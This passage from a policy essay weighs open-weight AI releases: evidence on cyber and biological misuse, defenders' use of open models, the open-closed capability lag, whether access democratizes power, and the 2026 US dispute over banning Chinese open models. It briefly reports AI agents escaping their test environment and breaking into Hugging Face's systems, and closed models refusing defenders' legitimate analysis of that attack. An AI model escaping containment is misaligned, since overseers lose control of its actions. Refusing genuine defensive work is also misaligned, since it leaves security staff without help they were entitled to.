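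But these cases are public because Anthropic screens requests to its own models. Downloaded models have no such screening, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains. Someone who used GLM-5.3 on a private server for the same attack would leave traces only on the victim's machines, and investigators can rarely tell from these which model wrote the code. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is the software that directs a model, so the hackers may have used an open or a closed model.

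Counts of known cases therefore understate misuse of open models compared with closed ones, but they don't show that misuse of open models is large. *Beyond the Binary*, which argues for stricter conditions on release, found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025. In June 2026, two months before GLM-5.3 came out, a researcher told Axios that the AI-made attacks seen so far were not very good.

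### Dangerous biology

In biology, the main worry is that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus they could not make alone. Two studies from early 2024 compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, and found accuracy gains too small to distinguish from chance. Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as reasons to doubt that lack of access to information was the main obstacle.

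The models have improved since then, and some later results are less reassuring. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants with the model scored 63% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The groups were small, and participants only had to write a plan. In the same year, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on a test of practical virology problems, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

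The best test of laboratory work, however, did not find a clear benefit from AI. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they tried harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also compatible with anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. This fits the 2014 argument by Jefferson and colleagues that some skills cannot be learned from written explanations.

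The participants used closed models, but the result applies to open ones too. CAISI rated the overall ability of GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so anyone can now download a model at least as capable in general as those the Active Site group had. No comparable trial seems to have tested models from 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute cautions that its cyberattack results are not evidence about other abilities. The evidence on biology is therefore older and weaker than the evidence on hacking, although the worst outcome in biology would be far more harmful.

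Developers can do more before release to reduce biological risks than hacking risks. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be harmful and found that it still fell short of o3, although it was slightly more capable in biology than earlier open models. Researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after long attempts to teach it the missing material, and its other abilities barely suffered. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model that writes good software has to learn most of what an attacker would want to know.

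### Defenders who use open models

Closed models can fail the people they are supposed to protect. After a break-in, a security team wants to show a model the attacker's code and ask what it does, which looks much like a request from an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues point out that using a closed model to look for flaws isn't necessarily misuse. The developer therefore has to guess who is asking, and a cautious one will turn away some defenders.

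In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff reportedly used a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse the attack after closed models refused. If so, a model that anyone can download helped to contain the attack. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it also had an urgent practical reason to use whatever worked. Running an open-weight model on its own machines also lets a team in that position avoid sending passwords and customers' data from its logs to another company.

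Defenders' largest known gains have come from a closed model. Fasano and colleagues report that selected organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program, used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Those organizations got the model months before any criminal could download an equivalent. Everyone outside the program had to wait, and the suspension of Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that even members could lose access overnight.

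A small company, a hospital in a poorer country or a volunteer who maintains free software can get an open model without having to persuade Anthropic or Washington for access, but it helps them only if they have the time and skill to use it. They were slow to install updates long before AI, so many will probably keep depending on the companies whose software they use.

### How long defenders have

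The lag between open and closed models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so defenders need to find and fix as many flaws as they can before one gains a dangerous ability.

The lag between open and closed models has shortened. *Beyond the Binary* cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is about four months. For cyberattack, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The institute warned then that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The open model GLM-5.3 was released in August and performed close to Mythos in Anthropic's own test.

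Four months is plenty of time to patch a browser that updates itself every week, but very little for a factory controller or hospital scanner whose software has not been updated in years. WannaCry disrupted English hospitals two months after Microsoft released the fix. Finding flaws faster also doesn't help much if overworked volunteers have to fix them.

The lag also helps identify which releases matter. Muse Spark Open came out after GLM-5.3 and was weaker overall, so Meta's decision to release it probably added little risk. The developer of the strongest open model adds the most risk. In August that was Zhipu, which gave its security partners about two weeks' head start. Researchers usually measure the lag from a model's release, so if closed developers released their models later, the measured lag could shrink without any increase in danger. A four-month lag is also an average over many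 tasks, and an attacker needs an open model to catch up on only one of them.

Most of the people who would be harmed by a mistaken release have no part in the decision. In Epoch AI's experiment, the victim is someone who opens a web page in an up-to-date browser. The WannaCry attack harmed patients whose appointments were cancelled. The clearest harm from open models today is to the women and children in faked sexual images, and better browsers or faster updates do not help them.

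## Does wider access spread power?

A woman who downloads an open-weight model can do things she could not do before, such as checking a contract or searching her own software for flaws. People who argue that release democratizes AI count this as a gain in power, and in one sense it is. But power can also mean influence over other people and over decisions that affect everyone, and the download gives her no say in what the developer builds next or in what other people do with their copies. If someone uses a copy to fake a picture of her, she has less control over her own life than before the release.

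### Being able to leave

The best argument that access spreads power is that it makes people less dependent on a single supplier. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organization treats badly can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Open weights make exit possible because customers can run the model elsewhere. Most customers can benefit without leaving, because a supplier that fears losing them has a reason to treat them well. For example, the threat of exit limits what DeepSeek can charge for running its own models.

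Being able to leave a supplier also matters when the supplier has done nothing wrong. A tradition in political philosophy associated with Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A company that could read its customers' requests, or cut them off, has this kind of power over them. When people run a model on their own computers, no supplier has this power over their use of that model. The European businesses that lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had done nothing to deserve it.

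People who have a model's weights can also examine and change it without permission. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for advice, Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, listed transparency, scientific research and a check on concentrated power among the benefits of open models. NTIA agreed in part. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* quotes its view that open models can help "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". But NTIA also warned that published weights could make the market look more diverse than it is, and that their benefits may depend on who has the data, computing power and skilled staff to use them.

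All this supports the claim that wider access gives people more independence, mainly those who can run a model or switch to another host. It does little to show that access gives people a say over the technology. Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes the same point in the announcement of a 2026 talk, *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*. She writes that generative AI is at people's fingertips, but that doesn't mean it is "truly in our hands".

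### Is access democratic?

Acosta-Navas and colleagues think that equating democratization with access misses what is valuable about democracy, which is a fair, free and equal way of making collective decisions about public matters. They also consider the view that a company could democratize AI by spreading its benefits. They think this leads back to collective decisions, because somebody would still have to decide what counts as a benefit and who hands it out.

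In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley distrusts "homogenizing" democracy, which looks for the majority's true values and then arranges everybody's life around them. In a pluralist democracy, shared rules stop any group from imposing its way of life on the rest, so Christians can't make other people go to church. By that reasoning, a vote on which chatbots adults may use could be less democratic than letting each adult choose.

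Masley's point is strong where the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing, as with a member of r/LocalLLaMA who wants help with a horror story, but weak where they fall on someone else. A man who fakes a nude picture of a colleague is imposing on her, and a pluralist has as much reason to object as anyone. The same model serves both people, so a developer can't release it to one without releasing it to the other.

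The second complaint is that one company makes an irreversible decision for everyone, as Stability AI did when it published Stable Diffusion. Future governments and voters who might have chosen differently can't undo the release. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) add in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer can't even make people install a corrected version, and that those who want to exploit a flaw have reason to keep the old one.

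Defenders of open release can correctly answer that a company that withholds a model also decides for everyone. Nobody voted on Anthropic's decision to keep its weights private either. But withholding a model is easier to reverse, because a legislature could order a company to release a closed model but can't recall the copies of an open one that thousands of strangers already have.

Irreversibility is a reason to wait, but a company might use the time to become so dominant that legislators hesitate to act, and people living under a dictatorship can't expect a legislature to act for them at all. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for a demanding standard of evidence for the most dangerous models than for a general ban. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues similarly think that open-sourcing had done more good than harm up to 2023, but that some future models would be too risky to publish,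 at least until society had better defences.

### What stays concentrated

IE University's *AI of the People, by the People, and for the People* makes the economic case that once everyone has the necessary knowledge, many groups can build their own systems and the technology giants lose some of their influence. That would follow if knowledge were the only scarce resource needed to build AI systems.

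The best-known reply is "Open (For Business)", a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker. In *Open Source*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Whittaker (2026) grants that open models are useful. A factory can run one without sending its data to a cloud company, and Signal, the messaging app of which she is president, uses a small one to blur faces in photographs on the user's phone. But she argues that building and running AI still takes huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and that the largest companies keep their distribution networks and their ability to set technical standards. She fears that governments will adopt open models and wrongly believe that they have become independent.

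Several mechanisms support her. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), companies with more computing power build better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. Publishing one model doesn't break that cycle. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes how a closed service also benefits from collecting its users' questions and ratings in one place, where they can help improve the next version. With an open model, this information stays scattered among the organizations that run it.

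The developer of an open model also chooses its initial values, which *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* treats as a form of power in itself. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has the same worry about countries that buy their own chips. Tang (2026) argues in *Democratization* that such a country has "just distributed the terminals" of a central authority if its model and the rules for it still come from Silicon Valley or Beijing. Owners of an open model can retrain it, which weakens this objection, but they need good data and staff to change more than its tone.

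A common answer to Whittaker is that openness helps other companies learn. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) criticizes the leading firms but expects their rivalry to produce spillovers, and says openness may let firms elsewhere catch up. For example, DeepSeek built the smaller versions of R1 by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs, so two competitors' releases helped DeepSeek reach people with ordinary computers.

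The companies that catch up this way still need thousands of chips and a lot of money, so openness seems better at adding strong suppliers than at giving power to people outside the industry. More suppliers still help, because customers get lower prices and no single company or government can cut everybody off. Whittaker is right about which resources stay concentrated, but her claim that open models don't challenge that concentration is too strong when it comes to prices.

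Cheap competition may make it hard for companies to fund new models. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, argued in July 2026 that if open models dominate, governments will end up providing them. This could happen if any host can sell a model for little more than the cost of running it. The company that trained the model may then never recover the cost of training, leaving only governments to pay for new ones.

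Private companies can avoid this by selling the computing power that free models need, as Alibaba does, or by charging large hosts. It is unclear whether that will pay for models that cost billions of dollars.

State provision might also be less alarming than it sounds, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* calls for public investment. The danger depends mainly on whether the state only pays for the model or also controls access to it. Public money paid for Apertus, but anyone can use it without the Swiss government knowing. A government that ran the only good chatbot, and could read what people asked it, would have far more power over them than any of today's AI companies.

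### Who can make use of access

Even if everyone can use a tool, some people will gain more from it than others. *The AI Democratization Paradox* uses a natural experiment at Wikipedia, where volunteers in more than 100 language communities received a machine-translation tool. The tool greatly increased the number of new articles without reducing their quality or readership, but communities that already had more resources got a disproportionate share of the gains. Volunteers didn't have to train or host anything, so computing power doesn't explain the difference.

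In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Ting-an Lin, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, asks whether wider access makes society more just. Lin borrows the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, in which an arrangement systematically burdens some groups and benefits others. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, an algorithm that many American hospitals used gave fewer medical resources to Black patients. Engineers chose the best data they had, hospitals bought the product and doctors followed its advice. If the same program had been free, more hospitals might have used it, and more Black patients would have missed out on care.

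Lin accepts that some ways of democratizing AI may reduce injustice, while others leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the details. She warns about "democracy washing", when people use the word "democratizing" so loosely that nobody examines what a particular release does.

Advocates of open models can reply that people can fix a model that serves them badly. Te Hiku Media did something like this for Māori, but it needed thousands of volunteers and years of work. The people a model serves badly often have the least money to fix it, so the freedom to modify it helps them mostly when someone else pays.

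### Should the public decide instead?

If democracy means making decisions together, the obvious alternative to handing out models is to give people a say over them. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes the most ambitious version of this, the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. People sometimes miscite the paper as an attack on equating access with democracy.

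He has five objections. First, the call doesn't meet any real need to make decisions about AI legitimate. Second, existing institutions already do much of what it asks for. Third, participation uses up resources, which creates new injustices. A nurse on night shifts, for instance, is less likely to attend a meeting than a retired lawyer. Fourth, public opinion can overlook moral problems or cause new ones. Fifth, participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to demand it. He would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions more democratic.

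Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend democratizing AI against its critics in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They identify eight "traps", sceptical arguments that look plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks and object only to rejecting it too early.

In her essay *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann answers the common objection that democracies make poor decisions because voters can be misinformed, slow, fickle or dismissive of experts. She admits all of this but thinks that control by company boards and technology elites is worse. She attributes many of these failures to weak newsrooms and underfunded civic groups, which she thinks a country can repair. She doesn't test the comparison with company boards, and it seems more convincing for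 some decisions than for others. The public is well placed to say how much risk is worth taking for more independence from large companies, but most people lack the expertise to judge whether a model can break into a browser.

The other objection is that democratic control would be good but is impossible, since a few companies already run AI and most people, including many elected officials, don't understand it. Zimmermann calls this fatalism self-fulfilling, because power stays where it is if the public does nothing. She mentions several German states whose police use software from the American company Palantir under bland local names, such as HessenData in Hesse. Citizens can have a view on such a contract without technical knowledge, as long as they know it exists.

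Neither reply fully answers Himmelreich, who trusts democratic institutions and thinks the existing ones can govern AI. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Noorman and Swierstra, 2023) answers him more directly, arguing that AI already affects the democratic processes that are supposed to control it, so relying on them unchanged isn't enough. His objection that participation duplicates existing governance is also weak for release decisions. No public institution took part in Stability's decision to publish Stable Diffusion, so a citizens' panel would not have duplicated anything.

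Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that giving people a say in a decision matters even when it doesn't improve the decision, because it is part of treating them as equals. They cite a 2019 experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer. Letting them discuss and change the result did make it seem fairer, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the discussion may simply have convinced people that the algorithm had found the best division. A small group dividing goods is also very different from millions of strangers affected by a model. Still, if the finding holds more widely, people who might be harmed by a release have a reason to want a hearing even if the developer would have released the model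 anyway.

### Other ways to share power

Publishing weights is one of several ways to share power over AI, and each serves a different sense of democratization.

| Method | What people get | Sense it mainly serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Their own copy of a model | Use and development | Nobody can undo it, and large models need expensive equipment |
| Public computing | Time on publicly funded machines | Development | Officials decide whose project gets the time |
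| Citizens' panels on release rules | A say in what developers may publish | Governance | Companies and governments can ignore the advice |
| Shared profits | Money or services | Profits | People get no influence over the models |
| Regulated access | Use of a powerful model under set rules | Use, and governance if the public sets the rules | The gatekeeper can refuse people or cut them off |

Public computing works best alongside open weights because, as *Beyond Release* (2025) points out, many researchers can't afford to run a large model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that universities need only enough computing power to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. Seger and colleagues note that a shortage of chips also hinders people who would misuse large models, so public programmes have to consider whom they supply.

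Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and private funders that builds AI for the public interest, started at a Paris summit in February 2025, as Graham describes in *Open Source Is Mischief*. Its founders announced about $400 million, a small sum by the industry's standards. Meta spent 35 times as much that June on a stake in Scale AI.

Citizens' panels give people a say in decisions, but how much depends on who has to act on their conclusions. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) propose a scale that rises as an organization hands over more of its decisions to a democratic process. They count Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as early steps. In Anthropic's 2023 project, about 1,000 Americans suggested and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained an experimental model on the result. Neither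 company let the participants decide whether to publish a model's weights.

Taiwan went further on a different problem, fraudulent advertisements, many of which used faked videos of well-known people. Its government held an online citizens' assembly about them in March 2024 and published draft laws in May, which the legislature passed in July. That speed answers a common worry that participation causes delay. Siddarth's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* describes this worry as part of a supposed choice between progress, participation and safety. Tang, who was digital minister when the assembly met, says that deepfake advertisements have since disappeared from social media in Taiwan. Given Tang's role and how absolute the claim is, an independent count would be more persuasive. The laws also worked through social media companies, which a government can fine. If a panel regretted the release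 of an open-weight model, there would be no such company to regulate.

Profit-sharing can spread wealth without spreading the technology. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. A similar fund for AI profits could help people who have no use for a model, including illustrators who lost work to one, but it wouldn't give them a say in the next release. The body in charge of the money might not be democratic either. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about 26% of the company, but the public doesn't elect the foundation's board.

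Regulated access is the closest substitute for publishing a dangerous model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues recommend giving researchers and auditors special access, so that outsiders can check a model while its developer keeps the weights. A law could also require a company to give customers notice, reasons and an appeal before it cuts them off. Most customers would then have much of the security against losing access that open weights promise, without having to buy the hardware to run a model. Such a law would not help Gladstein's dissident, because her own government would hear the appeal.

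## How is the argument used in the 2026 dispute over restricting open weights?

In July 2026 American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and hundreds of companies used a version of the democratization argument to oppose the restrictions. The dispute began on 16 July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July for anyone to download. K3 beat two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in blind tests of web programming, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

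### Plans for a ban

Some US officials had wanted limits on Chinese models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, a trade blacklist that would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared regulation would hold back innovation stopped these plans, but some of those colleagues had left by the time K3 came out.

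Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, then accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

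American companies with closed models stood to gain from restrictions. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that OpenAI and Anthropic were raising alarms about Chinese open models and asking the government to review models from lagging competitors such as Meta. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accused the leading closed laboratories of trying to "eliminate their open-source competition". He calls this regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that protect them from rivals.

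Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban. But Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI to work on strategy, had predicted that officials would create enough legal uncertainty to scare regulated businesses away from Chinese models without a ban. He wrote that there was "a happy middle ground here", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Sacks took this as a proposal and called it "completely unacceptable".

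Small companies organized before the large ones. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported that nearly 200 start-ups wrote to Trump that week asking him not to cut off the open models they build on. Newcomer adds that AI users feared paying far more without the Chinese models.

### The letter and its signatories

On 24 July, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" with 25 signatories. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft had shepherded the letter.

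The signatories made most of the democratization argument without using any form of "democratize" or "democracy". They wrote that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and warned against leaving critical technology with a few providers. But the beneficiaries they described were mainly organizations: start-ups, established businesses, universities and public institutions. The control they promised was a customer's control over its data and choice of supplier.

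Phil Zimmermann and Emad Mostaque argued that giving a tool away would protect people from governments or companies, whereas the signatories argued that it would help the United States to lead, and wrote of "American sovereignty and prosperity". In Seger and colleagues' terms, the signatories defended wider use, wider development and shared benefits. They said little about democratic governance beyond asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

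They conceded that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed systems can also fail, and that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits a product whose maker can correct it, but harm from open weights may be demonstrated only after thousands of people have copies.

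The first signatories included companies from several industries, and most had a commercial reason to sign.

| What they do | First signatories | How open weights can help them |
|---|---|---|
| Sell chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | Organizations that run their own models buy hardware |
| Sell software and cloud services | Microsoft, IBM, Box, ServiceNow, Replit, Perplexity, Telnyx | Cheaper models to host or build into products |
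| Sell security and data analysis | CrowdStrike, Palantir | Models that run inside a customer's own systems |
| Make open models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | Freedom to publish |
| Host or rank models | Hugging Face, Arena | More models and more visitors |
| Invest in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Emergence Capital | Lower costs for the companies they own part of |
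| Run non-profits or campaign | Linux Foundation, Mozilla, American Innovators Network | Support for the cause they promote |

The remaining signatory, Mariana Minerals, is a mining and refining company. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reported that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. That is true of the companies' own models only if Meta's Muse Spark doesn't count as a closed frontier model, and Microsoft also resells other companies' closed models.

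Nvidia's commercial interest is the easiest to see. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, but a hospital or factory that runs an open model has to buy chips from a company such as Nvidia. The letter's recommendations would spread the business of making models more widely, but they would not address the concentrated chip market, which is the source of Nvidia's own power. The argument can still be right even though Nvidia profits from it, and cheaper models do benefit customers.

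Although the letter did not mention China, it mattered most for Chinese models. Nvidia's leading open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's index, below the 53.9 of the model Moonshot had released before K3. A ban would therefore have denied American companies the best free model. Huang said that week that American firms should be allowed to use Chinese models and that talk of hidden back doors in them was a misconception.

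Google and OpenAI were absent from the first list of signatories and signed over the following weekend. The technology writer Mike Masnick says in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that their absence had quickly become the story. PPC Land counted 77 signatories at about that time. By 3 August more than 270 organizations had signed, including Amazon, according to the copy of Nvidia's letter on Microsoft's website.

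Signing did not commit anyone to publish anything. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying privately to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson described open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, which the company had not spelled out. The signatories had avoided the word "democratizing".

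### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He accepted much of the signatories' case for ordinary models, agreeing that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

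His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Such a government would not have to publish its models, and he thought the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He considered it irrelevant to this threat whether a model's weights are open.

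He also worried that criminals would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights might be riskier in this respect, because developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them. But he thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect AI companies like his from competition and said this had never been his goal.

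Amodei disputed the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories had been slightly more careful than he suggested, writing that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety, but they stated without qualification that open models broaden defenders' abilities.

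The evidence available that summer did not settle this. Hugging Face's use of an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse a July break-in at the company supports the signatories. Amodei's argument is strongest in theory on biology, but the trials of AI help for novices had found no clear benefit. GLM-5.3, released in August, gave more weight to his concern about cyberattacks.

He proposed three measures instead of a ban:

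1. Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
2. Crack down on "industrial-scale" distillation.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting weaker ones from start-ups and universities.

Under the third measure, testers would settle the dispute about attackers and defenders separately for each model. Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. Without Chinese cooperation, an American law could stop Meta but not Moonshot from publishing a dangerous model, and most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

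One reply, summed up in Masnick's headline, was that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that Amodei's position would allow American and European open models but ban Chinese ones based on unproven allegations of distillation. This goes further than his statement, which rejected a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. But he did not say how the government should punish distillation, and sanctions or a blacklist could cut American companies off from the same models as a ban would.

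Each measure would also help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls slow its Chinese rivals, limits on distillation protect its product, and a large company can pay for tests more easily than a small one. That doesn't make the measures wrong, and Amodei had publicly argued for chip controls since at least January 2025, long before K3. The reports of private lobbying are harder to assess, because "restrictions" could mean a ban or the measures he listed in public.

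In October Politico published a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complained that it was much weaker than the leading bill and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This complicates the charge that Anthropic wants heavy regulation to crush small competitors, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to propose weak rules. Hashim thought business interests had won out over safety, which fits a company protecting its own releases.

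### The dispute over distillation

Distillation gave critics of Chinese models an argument that didn't depend on the models being dangerous. Distilling a model takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch, and Amodei thinks this can bring Chinese laboratories to within a few months of American ones. In an April memo, Kratsios accused foreign companies of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In June, Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

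The case against K3 was weaker. Moonshot denied distilling it from other models, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open models, thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have much effect on K3. Just Security adds that a company with a real complaint about stolen intellectual property can take it to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can keep infringing products out of the country. It considers using national security powers for this purpose an abuse.

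The signatories defended distillation as a common technique and asked policymakers to treat unlawful extraction separately, through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei said he wanted the same thing. They disagree about where ordinary learning ends, and neither side defined that point precisely. Supporters of open models feared that a broad rule would also catch models that developers had built independently. Critics could answer Anthropic's complaint by pointing out that illustrators and authors object to AI companies training on their work without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

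If distillation contributed a lot to the best open models, releasing them partly redistributes capabilities that another company paid to develop. Someone who wants to spread power may welcome that, but open models would then depend on closed ones staying ahead and remaining accessible.

Anthropic has since made its own model harder to copy. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October the company limited how much of Claude's reasoning customers could extract, banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests. Anthropic said this had cut the extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%. Sacks suggested that such defences might make government action less necessary.

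### The argument between countries

China's leaders made their own version of the argument while American companies debated it. Xi Jinping had said in late 2025 that AI should be a public good for the international community. On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI needed "a symphony of global cooperation", not a solo by one country. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and warned of "new historical injustices" in access to AI. The day before the speech, 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, had agreed to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

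Xi makes Zuckerberg's argument about countries instead of people. In his version, a few countries hold a powerful technology, and sharing it would make the world fairer. The argument has some force for a government that watched Anthropic suspend Fable 5 for foreign customers in June. But it does not extend to Chinese citizens. Just Security notes that a company must submit its model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass strict content controls before offering it to the public there.

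Other governments want more independence too. The European Commission's 2025 strategy for using AI encourages public bodies to buy European products, with a focus on open source. India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, where one of the seven working groups was called Democratizing AI Resources. The group focused on access to resources such as computing power and data, which Whittaker says remain concentrated even when weights are open.

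Gladstein's dissident has a different interest from any of these governments. A state can use an open model to stop depending on an American company and then use the same model to watch its own people. Gladstein and Amodei both fear authoritarian governments, but Gladstein wants their opponents to have private models, while Amodei wants to keep chips from the governments. A country could do both unless its chip controls also slow the Chinese laboratories that make the best free models.

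People who wanted slower or more controlled releases also appealed to democracy. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's. Sam Altman supported developing such tools but wanted the government to hold them, so that decisions would go through democratic processes, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Altman was appealing to democratic governance, whereas a spokesperson for his company had described open source as democratizing access a week earlier.

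### What the government did

The administration had retreated from broad restrictions by early August. After the industry outcry, it turned to making American open models more competitive, The Decoder reported. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Industry officials did not expect harsh measures before Xi's planned visit to the United States in September, so diplomacy may also have played a part.

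On 4 August the White House briefed companies on a voluntary scheme for the government to review powerful models during the 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the scheme covered only closed models and would not restrict open models after their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were still considering adding open models.

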